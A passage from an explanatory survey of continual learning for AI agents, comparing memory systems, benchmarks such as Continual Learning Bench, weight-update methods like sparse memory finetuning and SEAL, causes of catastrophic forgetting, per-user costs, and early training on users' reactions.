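Mem0, a memory system from 2025, does this job automatically instead of leaving it to the agent. It extracts short statements from each step, stores them, and retrieves the most relevant ones for the next step. *SWE-Bench-CL* (Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, 2025) describes a similar memory for coding agents in more detail. After each task, the software stores a summary of the problem, the solution and whether it worked, along with a vector (a list of numbers that represents the summary's meaning). When a new task arrives, the software turns its description into a vector, finds the stored summaries with the closest vectors and puts them at the top of the prompt, up to a length limit. This would probably work for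 the orders table, because adding a "currency" field sounds much like adding a "region" field. It could fail if somebody asked the agent to "let accounting handle foreign payments", which may call for the same change but sounds different.

ACE (agentic context engineering) maintains a playbook of lessons and revises it after each task, once the outcome is known. The playbook can therefore record which approach worked, but revising it takes extra computation.

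*Reflexion* (Shinn and colleagues, 2023) described an early form of this idea. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong and read it before trying the same task again. The newer systems are also supposed to help with tasks the agent hasn't seen before.

### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared these four designs. Parth Asawa explained in an August 2026 talk (Snorkel AI, *Continual Learning Bench*, 2026) why the researchers couldn't string together problems from an existing test. Solving the first problem of a maths competition hardly helps with the second, so even a perfect learner would show no improvement. The researchers instead wrote six sequences of problems, each with a hidden structure that a model can't know from its training but can discover as it works. Experts in each field checked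 that the problems were realistic and that experience ought to help.

| Domain | Problems | What an agent can learn | What changes along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs | 19 | Where the code is and how to run its tests | A second repository replaces the first |
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones | More channels become active |
| Predicting disease survival | 20 | Which traits predict survival | Each of five studies has its own variables and patients |
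| Querying a database | 40 | Table names, units and other quirks | A migration alters the database halfway |
| Playing poker | 120 | The opponent's fixed habits | The opponent changes four times |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates by product and city | The agent sees a different store's data each year |

In the database task, the agent answers questions about product reviews. The column names are obscure, and electronics prices are in cents while other prices are in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct one scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, so an agent that remembers the units and table names scores higher. After question 20, a migration adds a second price column with updated prices and leaves the old column in place. Asawa says the researchers tell the agent about the migration, but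 the agent has to work out which of the facts it remembers are out of date.

To isolate the effect of memory, Asawa and colleagues also ran each system on every problem from a fresh start. They express the gain as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

*normalised gain = (reward with history − reward without history) / (maximum reward − reward without history)*

Suppose a system scores 0.55 with its history and 0.40 without it, out of a maximum of 1.0. Its normalised gain is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25, so experience produced a quarter of the possible improvement. A stronger system that goes from 0.80 to 0.85 also has a normalised gain of 0.25. The gain is negative if history makes the system worse.

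A system that does poor work can still have a high gain, so the researchers also report a normalised reward. It uses the same formula but always compares the system with GPT-5.4 working without history.

The gain measures the benefit of experience in general, not just of learning from consequences. An agent monitoring radio signals can improve just by remembering channels it saw earlier, even if it made no mistake about them. In the disease task, the agent never learns its score between studies. The database task comes closer to testing learning from consequences, because a wrong answer or a failed query can expose a false assumption.

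### Full context against dedicated memory systems

The table shows eight of the twelve systems in the paper. Its last column comes from Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, the project's public leaderboard, as of late November 2026. The costs are for one run through all six tasks.

| Memory | Model | Normalised reward | Gain in the paper | Cost | Gain on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
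| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 | 24.1% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 | 24.1% |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 | 18.2% |
| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 19.5% | $49.60 | 19.5% |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 | 18.9% |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 | 22.4% |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 | 15.6% |
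| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 | 7.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the highest gain and the highest reward, while ACE cost the most and gained only 8.6%. Asawa and colleagues concluded that keeping everything in context works better than the dedicated memory systems.

That conclusion holds for reward, but not for every comparison of gain. With GPT-5.4, Mem0's gain equalled that of full context in the paper and is higher on the leaderboard, at 22.4% to 18.9%. Snorkel AI doesn't explain why some of the figures changed. The paper's margins of error were wide, at 5.9 percentage points for Mem0 and 9.1 for full context, so it is unclear which helps GPT-5.4 more.

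Mem0 can have the larger gain and the smaller reward because its starting reward is lower. With no history, GPT-5.4 earned 4.3 out of 40 points on the database task in the Mem0 setup and 5.5 in the full-context setup. The gain therefore depends partly on how well the surrounding software works when its memory is empty.

The best design also varied with the task. In the database task, memory added 12.9 points with Mem0 and 8.3 with full context. In the radio signal task, it added 14.0 points out of 90 with Mem0 and 26.4 with full context. One likely reason is that a database question needs only a few facts, such as a column name, while a correct radio report has to include every channel. Mem0 retrieved ten memories at a time, but the full radio map has 13 channels.

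Claude Code, which keeps one continuous conversation and condenses it as it grows, did best on the database. Running Sonnet 4.6, it earned 22.1 points with history and 8.2 without.

Memory could also hurt performance. Over 120 hands of poker, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the standard unit of poker winnings) when it carried no memory from one hand to the next, but 115 when it had a notepad. The opponents followed fixed rules that an observant player could exploit, so accurate notes should have raised its winnings.

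Full context may look better in this benchmark than it would in a job, since the longest sequence has 120 problems and an employee's history is far longer. *EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 memory methods with long-context models and also found that long context remained highly competitive. Memory helped most when the current context wasn't enough or the task was hard, but no single form of memory worked well everywhere. Retrieval did well on tasks that depended on knowledge, while stored procedures did better on tasks that required actions, provided that the earlier experience matched the structure of the new task.

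### Wrong beliefs that survive correction

Asawa and colleagues report that the systems often held on to wrong beliefs formed early, even after learning that their answers were wrong. The database migration shows this problem, because an agent that keeps using the old price column will keep getting wrong answers. In his talk for Snorkel AI, Asawa suggested that written memory can make the problem worse, since a model may be confident in what it has written down and find it harder to revise. He offered this as an intuition and said that how to design better memory is an open question.

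Some agents made the opposite mistake and overreacted to recent results. In the sales task, one agent decided it had predicted too many sales of a bed frame in New York, so it forecast about 228 a year for the next five years. After the next score, it decided it had predicted too few, and forecast growth from 321 to 580. Its earlier view of long-run demand had no visible influence on either forecast.

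In other cases, the agent had the right notes and didn't use them. One agent in the disease task had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, but the current study lacked the variables that defined 28 of them. Earlier studies had measured those variables, and the agent had notes on them. It decided that the 28 groups belonged to another study and gave them all the same estimate, for which it received almost no credit.

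Wu, Passenger and Song (2026), in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, show in more detail how wrong beliefs persist. Their agent played the puzzle games described in the previous section, which come without instructions. It kept only its own scripts and notes between turns, but it could also search a complete log of the game. The researchers traced what happened to 4,786 scripts over seven runs. They treated each level as a new task because a strategy that clears one level can fail on the next.

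The agent never removed anything from its notes. In one game it correctly described the player's piece as two cells in size, then wrongly corrected this to one cell, and 80 actions later went back to two. Both descriptions stayed in the file, with neither marked as withdrawn. This did little damage because the agent could check the log. Without the log, it would have had no way to tell which note to believe. An agent could therefore benefit from keeping the original record even if it normally reads only a summary.

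The agent's most damaging errors came from facts that were true on one level and false on the next. In one game, the direction of a control reversed on level five and changed back on level six. In all three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent carried the old direction into level five. In one run, it corrected the value in its script, carried the corrected value into level six and was wrong again. In the other two, it rewrote the script so that it had to supply the direction on each level. On level six of those runs, it tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions.

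The same distinction would matter for the migration. A note to count the rows before adding a compulsory field stays useful after the orders table changes, while a note that the table is empty may be true today and cause a failure next month.

### Testing retention and transfer

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that improvement on a single task does not show that an agent can retain, revise or transfer what it has learned, and that researchers have to test each ability separately.

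Asawa and colleagues split the gain into two parts. One part came from the first problem after each change, when the agent had only its older experience to rely on. The rest came from later problems, when it had already seen something of the new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most from before each change but adapted less well afterwards. ACE and full-context GPT-5.4 carried over almost nothing, and their gain came almost entirely from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

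*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks in which a later task can reuse a solution, a piece of evidence or a procedure from an earlier one. It compares these with ordinary sequences, which don't guarantee that anything can be reused. The controlled sequences distinguished good memory designs from bad ones more clearly than the ordinary sequences, which hardly did so at all. A poor result on an ordinary sequence may therefore mean only that there was little to reuse. On ordinary sequences and on tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. This is a problem for using such agents at work, where nobody arranges the tasks so that each one prepares the agent for the next.

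AgentMemoryBench, introduced in *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* (2026), has five modes, which measure improvement, retention, forgetting, generalisation and the handling of conflicting knowledge. It also mixes two kinds of memory that researchers usually test separately: what an agent has learned about doing its tasks, and what it knows about a particular user. Designs with a single memory had trouble with this mixture. The paper proposes separate stores, with a small component that chooses which one to read or update.

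A test can't show how much memory contributes to an agent's performance unless it also runs agents whose memory has been reset. The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) consists of 120 professional jobs, each with five assignments that build on one another. (CL-bench is a different test, which measures whether a model can apply knowledge that experts have put in its context.) An agent has to pass each assignment to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the 600 assignments when it was allowed one revision after feedback. It finished only 23.3% of the jobs, but this doesn't by itself show that it failed to build on experience, because failing any assignment ended the job. It passed the fifth assignment in 28 of the 40 jobs where it got that far. The exam has no comparison with agents reset before each job, which the team says would be needed to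 measure the contribution of memory.

### Whether the content of the notes matters

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison on machine learning research. An agent had 30 minutes to build a model that predicted something, such as electricity use, and then moved on to a related problem. One copy kept its conversation, code and results, while the other started from scratch each time.

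They also tested the notes separately from the rest of the history. Agents worked on a series of energy forecasting problems, starting each in a new session, and the only history they could receive was written "insight cards" from earlier problems. Each card recorded a claim, the evidence for it, and the conditions in which it might fail. Some agents received cards from the same series, some from an unrelated series, and some received none.

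If the agents were using the cards' content, relevant cards should have helped more than unrelated ones. Relevant cards improved the first solutions of three of the four agents tested by 2.6 to 5.9 points out of 100, but they made no consistent difference to the final results. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, relevant and unrelated cards produced similar final gains over having no cards. Both kinds may have encouraged good habits, such as checking a result before relying on it. Kwon and colleagues similarly found that, within a single task, models improved about as much with random rewards as with real ones. Comparing agents with and without notes can therefore overstate how much an agent has learned from its particular experience, though the card experiment used only one short series of problems.

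Relevant notes could also be too specific. In one case, detailed cards led Sonnet 4.6 to stick with a weaker type of forecasting model.

### Whether stronger models make better use of memory

In the main experiment, Qin and colleagues compared five models with and without their full history. The last column gives the effect on the best score so far, averaged over the 30 minutes. This average is higher when a model finds a good solution early.

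| Model | Final score without history | Effect of history on final score | Effect on average score over the 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |

History made every model faster. A quarter of the way to the deadline, the agents with history led by an average of 24.0 points, but by the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2. They mostly benefited from reaching a working solution sooner or starting with a better one. When the researchers removed both advantages, history no longer helped any model. So the agents had learned how to start this kind of work, but not how to get better at improving a solution.

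Only Sonnet 4.6, the weakest of the five models without history, ended with clearly better results. Qin and colleagues suggest that stronger models have less room to gain because they already do well from a fresh start. Dividing each model's change in score by its remaining room, as Asawa and colleagues do, gives a rough check. By this measure, Sonnet gained about 26% of its distance to 100, while Opus 5 lost about 4%. Opus 5 scored below 100, so it had some room to gain in principle, although a perfect score may be impossible on noisy data. Most of the comparisons also use only a single pair of runs, so the small losses may be due to chance.

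Continual Learning Bench also gives little support to the idea that stronger models gain more. With full context, Opus 4.7 gained less than the smaller Sonnet 4.6 (19.5% against 25.4%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than Gemini 3 Flash (6.2% against 16.4%). These figures account for the room to improve. But the models that are stronger in general may not be stronger on these tasks. In poker, for example, when neither model had any history, Opus 4.7 won only about half as much as Sonnet 4.6.

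Two other benchmarks found large differences between models, but neither showed that the strongest models gain most. *SCLATE* (2026) ran ten models with the same agent software and memory systems and found that the models used the same memory very differently. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has five series of 100 linked tasks. Working through a series in order generally helped, but the benefit varied greatly with the model and the subject.

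For the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic tested the model on Slay the Spire, a card game in which a defeat sends the player back to the beginning. Anthropic reported that files kept from one game to the next improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as they improved that of the older Opus 4.8. It also reported that Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often.

The test suits the question well, because a player who keeps losing has to carry lessons from one game to the next. But Anthropic gave only the ratios. If Opus 4.8 went from 10 points to 12 and Fable 5 went from 20 to 26, for example, Fable 5 gained three times as many points, but its score rose by 30%, compared with 20% for Opus 4.8. The ratios also don't show whether Fable 5 wrote better notes or played better with notes of the same quality. Giving each model the other's notes would help separate these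 explanations.

Wu and colleagues offer some evidence that a stronger model is more likely to carry code from one level into a later one. Only the runs with Opus 5 did this, usually by copying a general function into a new script and leaving out the details of the old level. The runs with Opus 4.7 and a small Qwen model rewrote some of their scripts and abandoned the rest. The Opus 5 runs also cleared far more levels, but the runs had different instructions and move limits, so the difference can't be credited to the model alone.

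In late November, the Continual Learning Bench leaderboard listed no model newer than Opus 4.7, so it left out Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that these newer models may do better, since the best score rose steeply in the second half of 2026 even in the standard harness, where a model has only its own notes. Some of that improvement must come from better play on each move, but the scores don't show how much without a run in which Fable 5.2 loses its notes.

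## Experiments that change the weights after training

An agent that stores its experience as text has to find the right note and then act on it, and the agents in the memory tests sometimes did neither. If an update put the lesson into the weights, the model wouldn't have to look anything up. But the update might damage something the model already knew, or store the lesson in a form the model can recite but not use.

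### Where a prompt is enough

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Two methods, the ACE playbook and GEPA, revise the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. In GEPA, a model reflects on its results and rewrites its instructions. Four methods train all the weights. The last two compress earlier text into a small trained component or a temporary weight change. The tests cover four kinds of change: new subjects, revised facts, a slow trend, and an environment that the agent alters through its actions.

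In the first test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA improved finance performance by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain when it moved on to biology. This is partly because of the rule that each method carries a single prompt forward. A company could save the finance prompt and switch back to it. Self-distillation did best, and was the only method that ended at or above its starting level in all three subjects. It trains the model on new examples while keeping its outputs close to those of its previous version.

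The second test used facts that changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts because it could write them down, and it also had the advantage of choosing its edits by their score on a set of changed facts. The data in the first run included many Wikipedia edits that only altered formatting, and self-distillation lowered the score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15. When the researchers repeated the test with cleaner data, self-distillation no longer lowered that score, but it did not learn the new facts either. Reinforcement learning with GRPO did learn some of them, raising the score on the last batch to about 0.22, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

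The third test was to predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual report. Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on later years, while prompt revision and GRPO became less accurate on them. This is weak evidence for self-distillation, because each year had only 50 test reports, and random guessing would get at least 31 of 50 right about 6% of the time.

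In the fourth test, an agent worked through linked steps in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training the 8-billion-weight model on a stronger agent's successful runs, rather than on its own failures, raised its success from zero to 40.0%. The two gains can't be compared directly because the models differ.

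A prompt therefore seems to be enough when the lesson is a fact or procedure that someone can write down, such as the rule about required database fields. The case for weight updates is stronger when one system must keep several skills, or when the evidence is spread thinly over hundreds of examples.

### Reciting a fact and using it

The same information can affect a model differently depending on whether it is in the context or the weights. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash descriptions of invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They then gave the model a description and asked it to pick the matching name from four options.

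The model almost always answered correctly when the whole dataset was in its context, but after fine-tuning on sentences that put the name first, it was almost always wrong, which is worse than chance. It picked other celebrities, whose names had come after a description during training. Fine-tuning had taught the model to continue sentences in one direction.

Fine-tuning did better when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge, because other facts could support the reversed conclusion. It also did much better when a model first read the training data in context and wrote rephrasings, reversals and inferences, which were added to that data. With these additions, fine-tuning matched or beat in-context learning in many of the tests. A model can therefore draw conclusions in context and then retain them through fine-tuning.

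O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found a similar difference using facts such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". They trained some models on the same statement in two fixed formats and others on 24 varied examples, including questions and consequences. They then graded answers strictly, for reaching the correct conclusion, and leniently, for including the relevant fact. Lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones for models trained on the repeated statement, but only 3 to 4 points higher for those trained on varied examples. A model trained on one bare record of a failed migration might likewise describe the failure correctly and still write the same faulty script for the next table.

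### Why learning one thing damages another

Catastrophic forgetting happens because different skills share weights. Take a model with two weights, *a* and *b*, which multiplies its first input by *a* and its second by *b* and adds the results. On an old task, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. With both weights at 1, the model gets it right. On a new task, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 3, but the model answers 1, an error of 2. With a step size of 0.5, gradient descent makes this change:

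*new a = 1 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 2*

*new b = 1 + 0.5 × 2 × 0 = 1*

The answer to the new task improves from 1 to 2. But the old task also uses *a*, so its answer changes from 2, which was correct, to 3. If training continues until the new answer is correct, *a* reaches 3 and the old answer becomes 4.

Setting *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 would have let the model answer both tasks correctly. Training did not find that solution because the new example contained no information about the old task. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. But somebody adapting another company's model often lacks the original data, and the amount of material to replay grows as the model learns more.

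*A Deafening Silence* (October 2026) traces much of the damage in language models to how further training affects tokens that are absent from the new text. A model has a set of output weights for every token in its vocabulary. Each training step adjusts these weights to make the correct next token more likely and all the others slightly less likely. If a developer continues training on Korean text, for example, tokens that never occur in it are only pushed down. Each push is tiny, but Adam, a common training algorithm, rescales updates by their usual size, which makes these pushes full-sized.

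A one-line change to the training algorithm removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in seven stable configurations, with models of up to 12 billion weights. It didn't reduce what the models learned from the new text. The change removed 79.8% of the forgetting when combined with replay in a test with Korean. It has to operate during training, because repairing the affected weights afterwards recovered less than 5% of what the model had lost.

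O'Neill and colleagues measured how forgetting builds up when a model is trained on facts one at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B on 20 invented facts, using a small adapter for each fact and merging it into the weights before starting the next. At the end, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts, while the model trained on varied examples answered 46%. The original model scored 91% when the relevant fact was in its prompt, although under lenient grading.

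In a second experiment, how well the model retained a fact depended more on the training data for later facts than on the data for the fact itself. The researchers taught the model one fact and then ten others. When they taught the ten as repeated statements, the model retained 8% to 9% accuracy on the first fact, regardless of how it had learned that fact. When they taught the ten with varied examples, it retained 44% to 48%.

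Leaving the earlier weights untouched didn't solve the problem either. Another version of the experiment added a new adapter for each fact and kept the earlier ones frozen but active. Accuracy on the harder questions about earlier facts was 44.4%, about the same as with merged adapters. All the adapters contribute to the same output, so a new one can interfere with an old one without changing its weights.

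Some of the forgotten knowledge was still in the models. In 54 cases where a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, the researchers measured the probability it assigned to the original statement. Typically, 69% of the increase in probability from learning the fact remained. Better prompting or retraining might recover some of that knowledge, but a user who asks an ordinary question still gets the wrong answer.

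### Losing the ability to learn

A network that keeps training can also get worse at learning new things, an effect called loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a long series of image tasks. Each task had two categories, such as cats and houses, and the researchers tested the network only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs couldn't lower its score. By the 2,000th task, networks that had reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks did about as badly as a simple linear network, or worse.

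The same thing happened to a simulated robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. It improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, even though its environment hadn't changed. After 20 million steps, it failed every episode. Many units in its networks had stopped responding to any input, and others had become too similar to each other to be useful.

Dohare, Sutton and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation as a remedy. It makes the usual weight updates but also keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes to later layers, and it occasionally resets one of the least useful units. The reset unit gets random incoming weights, as at the start of training, and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it adds nothing to the network's output. The algorithm doesn't reset that unit again until the unit has had time to become useful. In one network, it reset a unit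 in the last layer about once every 200 updates. Continual backpropagation largely preserved the ability to learn in the image and robot tests. A simpler method that keeps weights small also helped in many cases.

The episode summary published by Sequoia Capital links Sutton's 2026 claim that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" to the ideas behind this algorithm. But the 2024 experiments were about plasticity, which the paper distinguishes from forgetting. In one of them, the researchers kept training the network on old categories to remove forgetting from the comparison. They didn't test language models because a systematic study would have cost too much. Sutton also proposes individual step sizes, which would address forgetting more directly, but he and Javed haven't yet shown the whole method working in a large language model.

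The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* is also optimistic, arguing that learning in the weights may be closer than people commonly assume if recent techniques scale. The evidence from language models is that forgetting can be greatly reduced, but even the 12-billion-weight models in *A Deafening Silence* are small by commercial standards, and O'Neill and colleagues' model lost access to many facts after only 20 updates. Loss of plasticity may take much longer to appear. Dohare and colleagues found that it was often severe over many tasks but might not occur over a few, so a short experiment is weak evidence about a model that updates every day for years.

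### Updating only a few weights

If shared weights cause forgetting, one solution is to avoid changing the ones that other skills use most. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots. Each slot holds trainable weights, and the model consults only a few for each token. When a new fact arrives, the method scores the slots as follows and updates the 500 with the highest scores:

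*score = share of lookups for the new fact × log( / (background batches using the slot + 1))*

The background consists of 1,000 batches of ordinary text. If a slot appears in all of them, the second factor is log(1001/1001) = 0, so the update generally won't change that slot. If a slot appears in only nine, the factor is log(1001/10), or about 4.6. Such a slot probably holds something specific, and changing it should do less harm.

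The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, by 71% with an adapter and by 11% with sparse updates. The sparse method learned at least as much about the new facts. Part of its advantage came from a different training algorithm, which reduced forgetting for this method but did not similarly help the others. When all three methods used the same algorithm, the sparse method still forgot less.

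The original experiment used a model built with the memory layer from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to models that are already pretrained, which would make the method easier to adopt. In its tests, sparse updates again caused little forgetting, while training all the weights taught the model little and badly damaged its performance on school maths problems.

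### Training data written by the model

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a model to write its own study material. Their system, SEAL, reads a passage and writes statements that follow from it. The software then trains an adapter on the passage and the statements, and tests the updated model with questions without showing it the passage. During practice, the model tries five sets of statements for each passage, and training reinforces those that lead to better answers.

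The researchers tested SEAL with Qwen2.5-7B on one passage at a time and on 200 passages together. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly without seeing the text.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| With the model's own statements, before practice | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| With statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
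| With SEAL's statements, after practice | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone had almost no effect. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that training works better when a model has first spelled out what the text implies. Practice made a 7-billion-weight model's study material slightly more effective than GPT-4.1's.

SEAL didn't prevent forgetting. When the researchers updated the model on one passage after another, its performance on earlier passages gradually declined. The practice stage also needs questions with known answers, which a company's daily work rarely supplies. The researchers suggest that the model could write its own test questions while the passage is still in its context. That might work for the contents of a document, but a model that has misunderstood why its migration failed could repeat the mistake in the answers to its own questions.

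### Weights that change while the model reads

Test-time training updates the weights for the current input, often just before the model answers. In a second experiment, Zweiger and colleagues used it on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that each contain a few solved examples and one to solve. The software made more training examples by rotating, flipping or otherwise altering the solved ones, trained an adapter on them and then attempted the puzzle.

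SEAL learned to choose how to alter the examples and which training settings to use. With a 1-billion-weight model, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer after practice, compared with 20% before. The model solved none of the puzzles when the examples were only in its context. The test covered only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each. The researchers had selected puzzles that a good training setup could solve, and a setup designed by people solved them all.

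The weights usually return to their earlier values when the task ends, so what the model learned can be lost as completely as anything in its context. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests a model that changes some of its weights as it reads and resets them between inputs. On the share-price test, its accuracy averaged 46.9% and never clearly differed from the untrained model's. Because its weight changes were temporary, the model couldn't accumulate a weak signal over several years of reports. Such a system would still forget its mistakes from earlier inputs, even though Sutton's complaint that a model's weights never change wouldn't apply to it.

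In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) look for a middle ground between temporary and permanent changes. They describe an ordinary transformer as having two extremes, with attention that responds to every new token and long-term knowledge held in weights that never change after training. Their design, Hope, adds blocks of weights that update at different rates. Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon lose what they store, while slow blocks keep information longer. If a fast block loses something, a slower one may still supply part of it.

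The researchers rebuilt Llama 3 models of up to 8 billion weights in this way and continued training them on 15 billion tokens. In one test, the models learned to translate from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with little training text. When the languages were learned one after the other, ordinary in-context learning performed much worse. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory nearly matched what in-context learning had achieved on each language separately. Hope also beat in-context learning and two other methods at sorting texts into a growing number of categories, including 77 kinds of banking query.

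These results support having more than two speeds of learning, but they come from translation, classification and reading tasks, none of which involved an agent's own failed actions. The models the researchers trained from scratch were also smaller, with at most 1.3 billion weights.

### What drives the update

Most of these methods train a model to predict text. If developers trained a model this way on a plain record of a failed migration, the update would raise the probability of every word in the record, including the faulty script. The model might get better at predicting the error message but also become more likely to cause the error. For the model to learn to avoid the error, a person or an automated process has to mark the script as a failure or rewrite the record with the right procedure.

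| Method | Signal for the update | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | The wording of new facts or documents | Until later updates overwrite it |
| SEAL in practice | Scores on questions after each trial update | Until later updates overwrite it |
| SEAL on a new passage | The passage and the model's own statements about it | Until later updates overwrite it |
| Test-time training | Examples or text in the current input | Usually until the task ends |
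| Hope | Prediction errors on the incoming text | Longer in the slower blocks |
| GRPO | Scores for the model's own answers | Until later updates overwrite it |

GRPO comes closest to learning from consequences, because it makes answers more or less likely according to how they turned out. In the tests above, it improved results on revised facts, where the score was reliable, but made them worse on share prices. A share can rise for reasons unrelated to the company's report, so the reward often reinforced bad reasoning. A landlord's reply to a tenant's letter is a similarly noisy signal, so a system that updates its weights also needs a way to judge which outcomes to learn from.

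*CLaaS* (2026) describes a test in which a model defends itself against hostile messages and a verifier reports how each attempt went. The control receives the same feedback in its prompt but no weight updates, and drops the oldest entries when the prompt exceeds 20,000 tokens. This is a better comparison than an untrained model without the feedback, which would lack both the information and the updates. Liu's experiment, described at the start, also used a model's own graded errors.

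### The cost of separate weights for each user

If every user's model learned from that user's work, the operator would have to store and serve a separate set of weights for each user. A full copy of Qwen3-4B takes about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. An adapter like those in O'Neill and colleagues' main experiment has about 33 million weights and takes 66 megabytes. For a million users, adapters would take 66 terabytes and full copies would take 8,000. An adapter is also easy to delete if it has learned something wrong, provided the operator hasn't merged it into the main model.

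Computation could cost more than storage. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, training all the weights on 500 examples took up to an hour on eight H100 chips. Giving a million users one such update a day could keep about 333,000 chips running around the clock. Smaller updates need much less computation. SEAL took 30 to 45 seconds to train an adapter and test the result. At that speed, a million updates a day would occupy 350 to 520 machines like the one in the experiment. These estimates are for models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and larger models would need more.

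Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) argues that "the cost of continual learning scales with generality", and that continual learning therefore goes together with specialised models. Baseten runs AI models for other companies, so it would benefit from a shift to specialised models. The argument is plausible, because a model that only handles one company's databases has fewer unrelated skills that further training could damage. Baseten also points out that if everything is kept in context instead, the stored context can eventually take up more memory than the model's weights.

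*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is less the computing time than the loss of certification, such as benchmark results, security reviews and integration tests. After an ordinary update, an operator would have to repeat the tests or decide which old results still apply. If each user had separate weights, the operator would have to do this for every user's model. The paper proposes updates that let the model learn without changing the released file.

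## Experiments that train on users' reactions

A deployed model rarely has known answers to check its work against, so a system that updates its weights from this work needs another way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Sometimes the environment shows whether an attempt worked, as when a database rejects a migration. Otherwise the system has to rely on what the user says next, the model's assessment of its own work, or a separate model that interprets the user's reaction. Any of these can be wrong, and training on a failure mistaken for a success makes the model more likely to repeat it.

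*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attempt to train a small chatbot on its conversations with paid crowdworkers. A classifier estimated from each person's reply whether the conversation was going well. If it seemed to be, the software saved the reply as an example for the chatbot to imitate. Otherwise, the chatbot apologised and asked what it should have said, and it was later trained to predict the answer. When the new data was added to 20,000 examples of conversation between people, the chatbot's accuracy at picking the right reply out of 20 rose from 30.3% to 39.7%. With 131,000 examples, it rose only from 44.7% to 46.3%.

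On average, 20,000 corrections helped about as much as 60,000 replies from people who seemed satisfied. Training on the chatbot's own replies did harm, even when the classifier rated them well. Adding 32,000 of them to the larger training set lowered accuracy from 44.7% to 40.4%. The chatbot's uncertainty was also a poor guide to its mistakes. About 60% of the alarms it raised were false, compared with 16% for a classifier that read the person's reaction.

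### Learning from the user's next message

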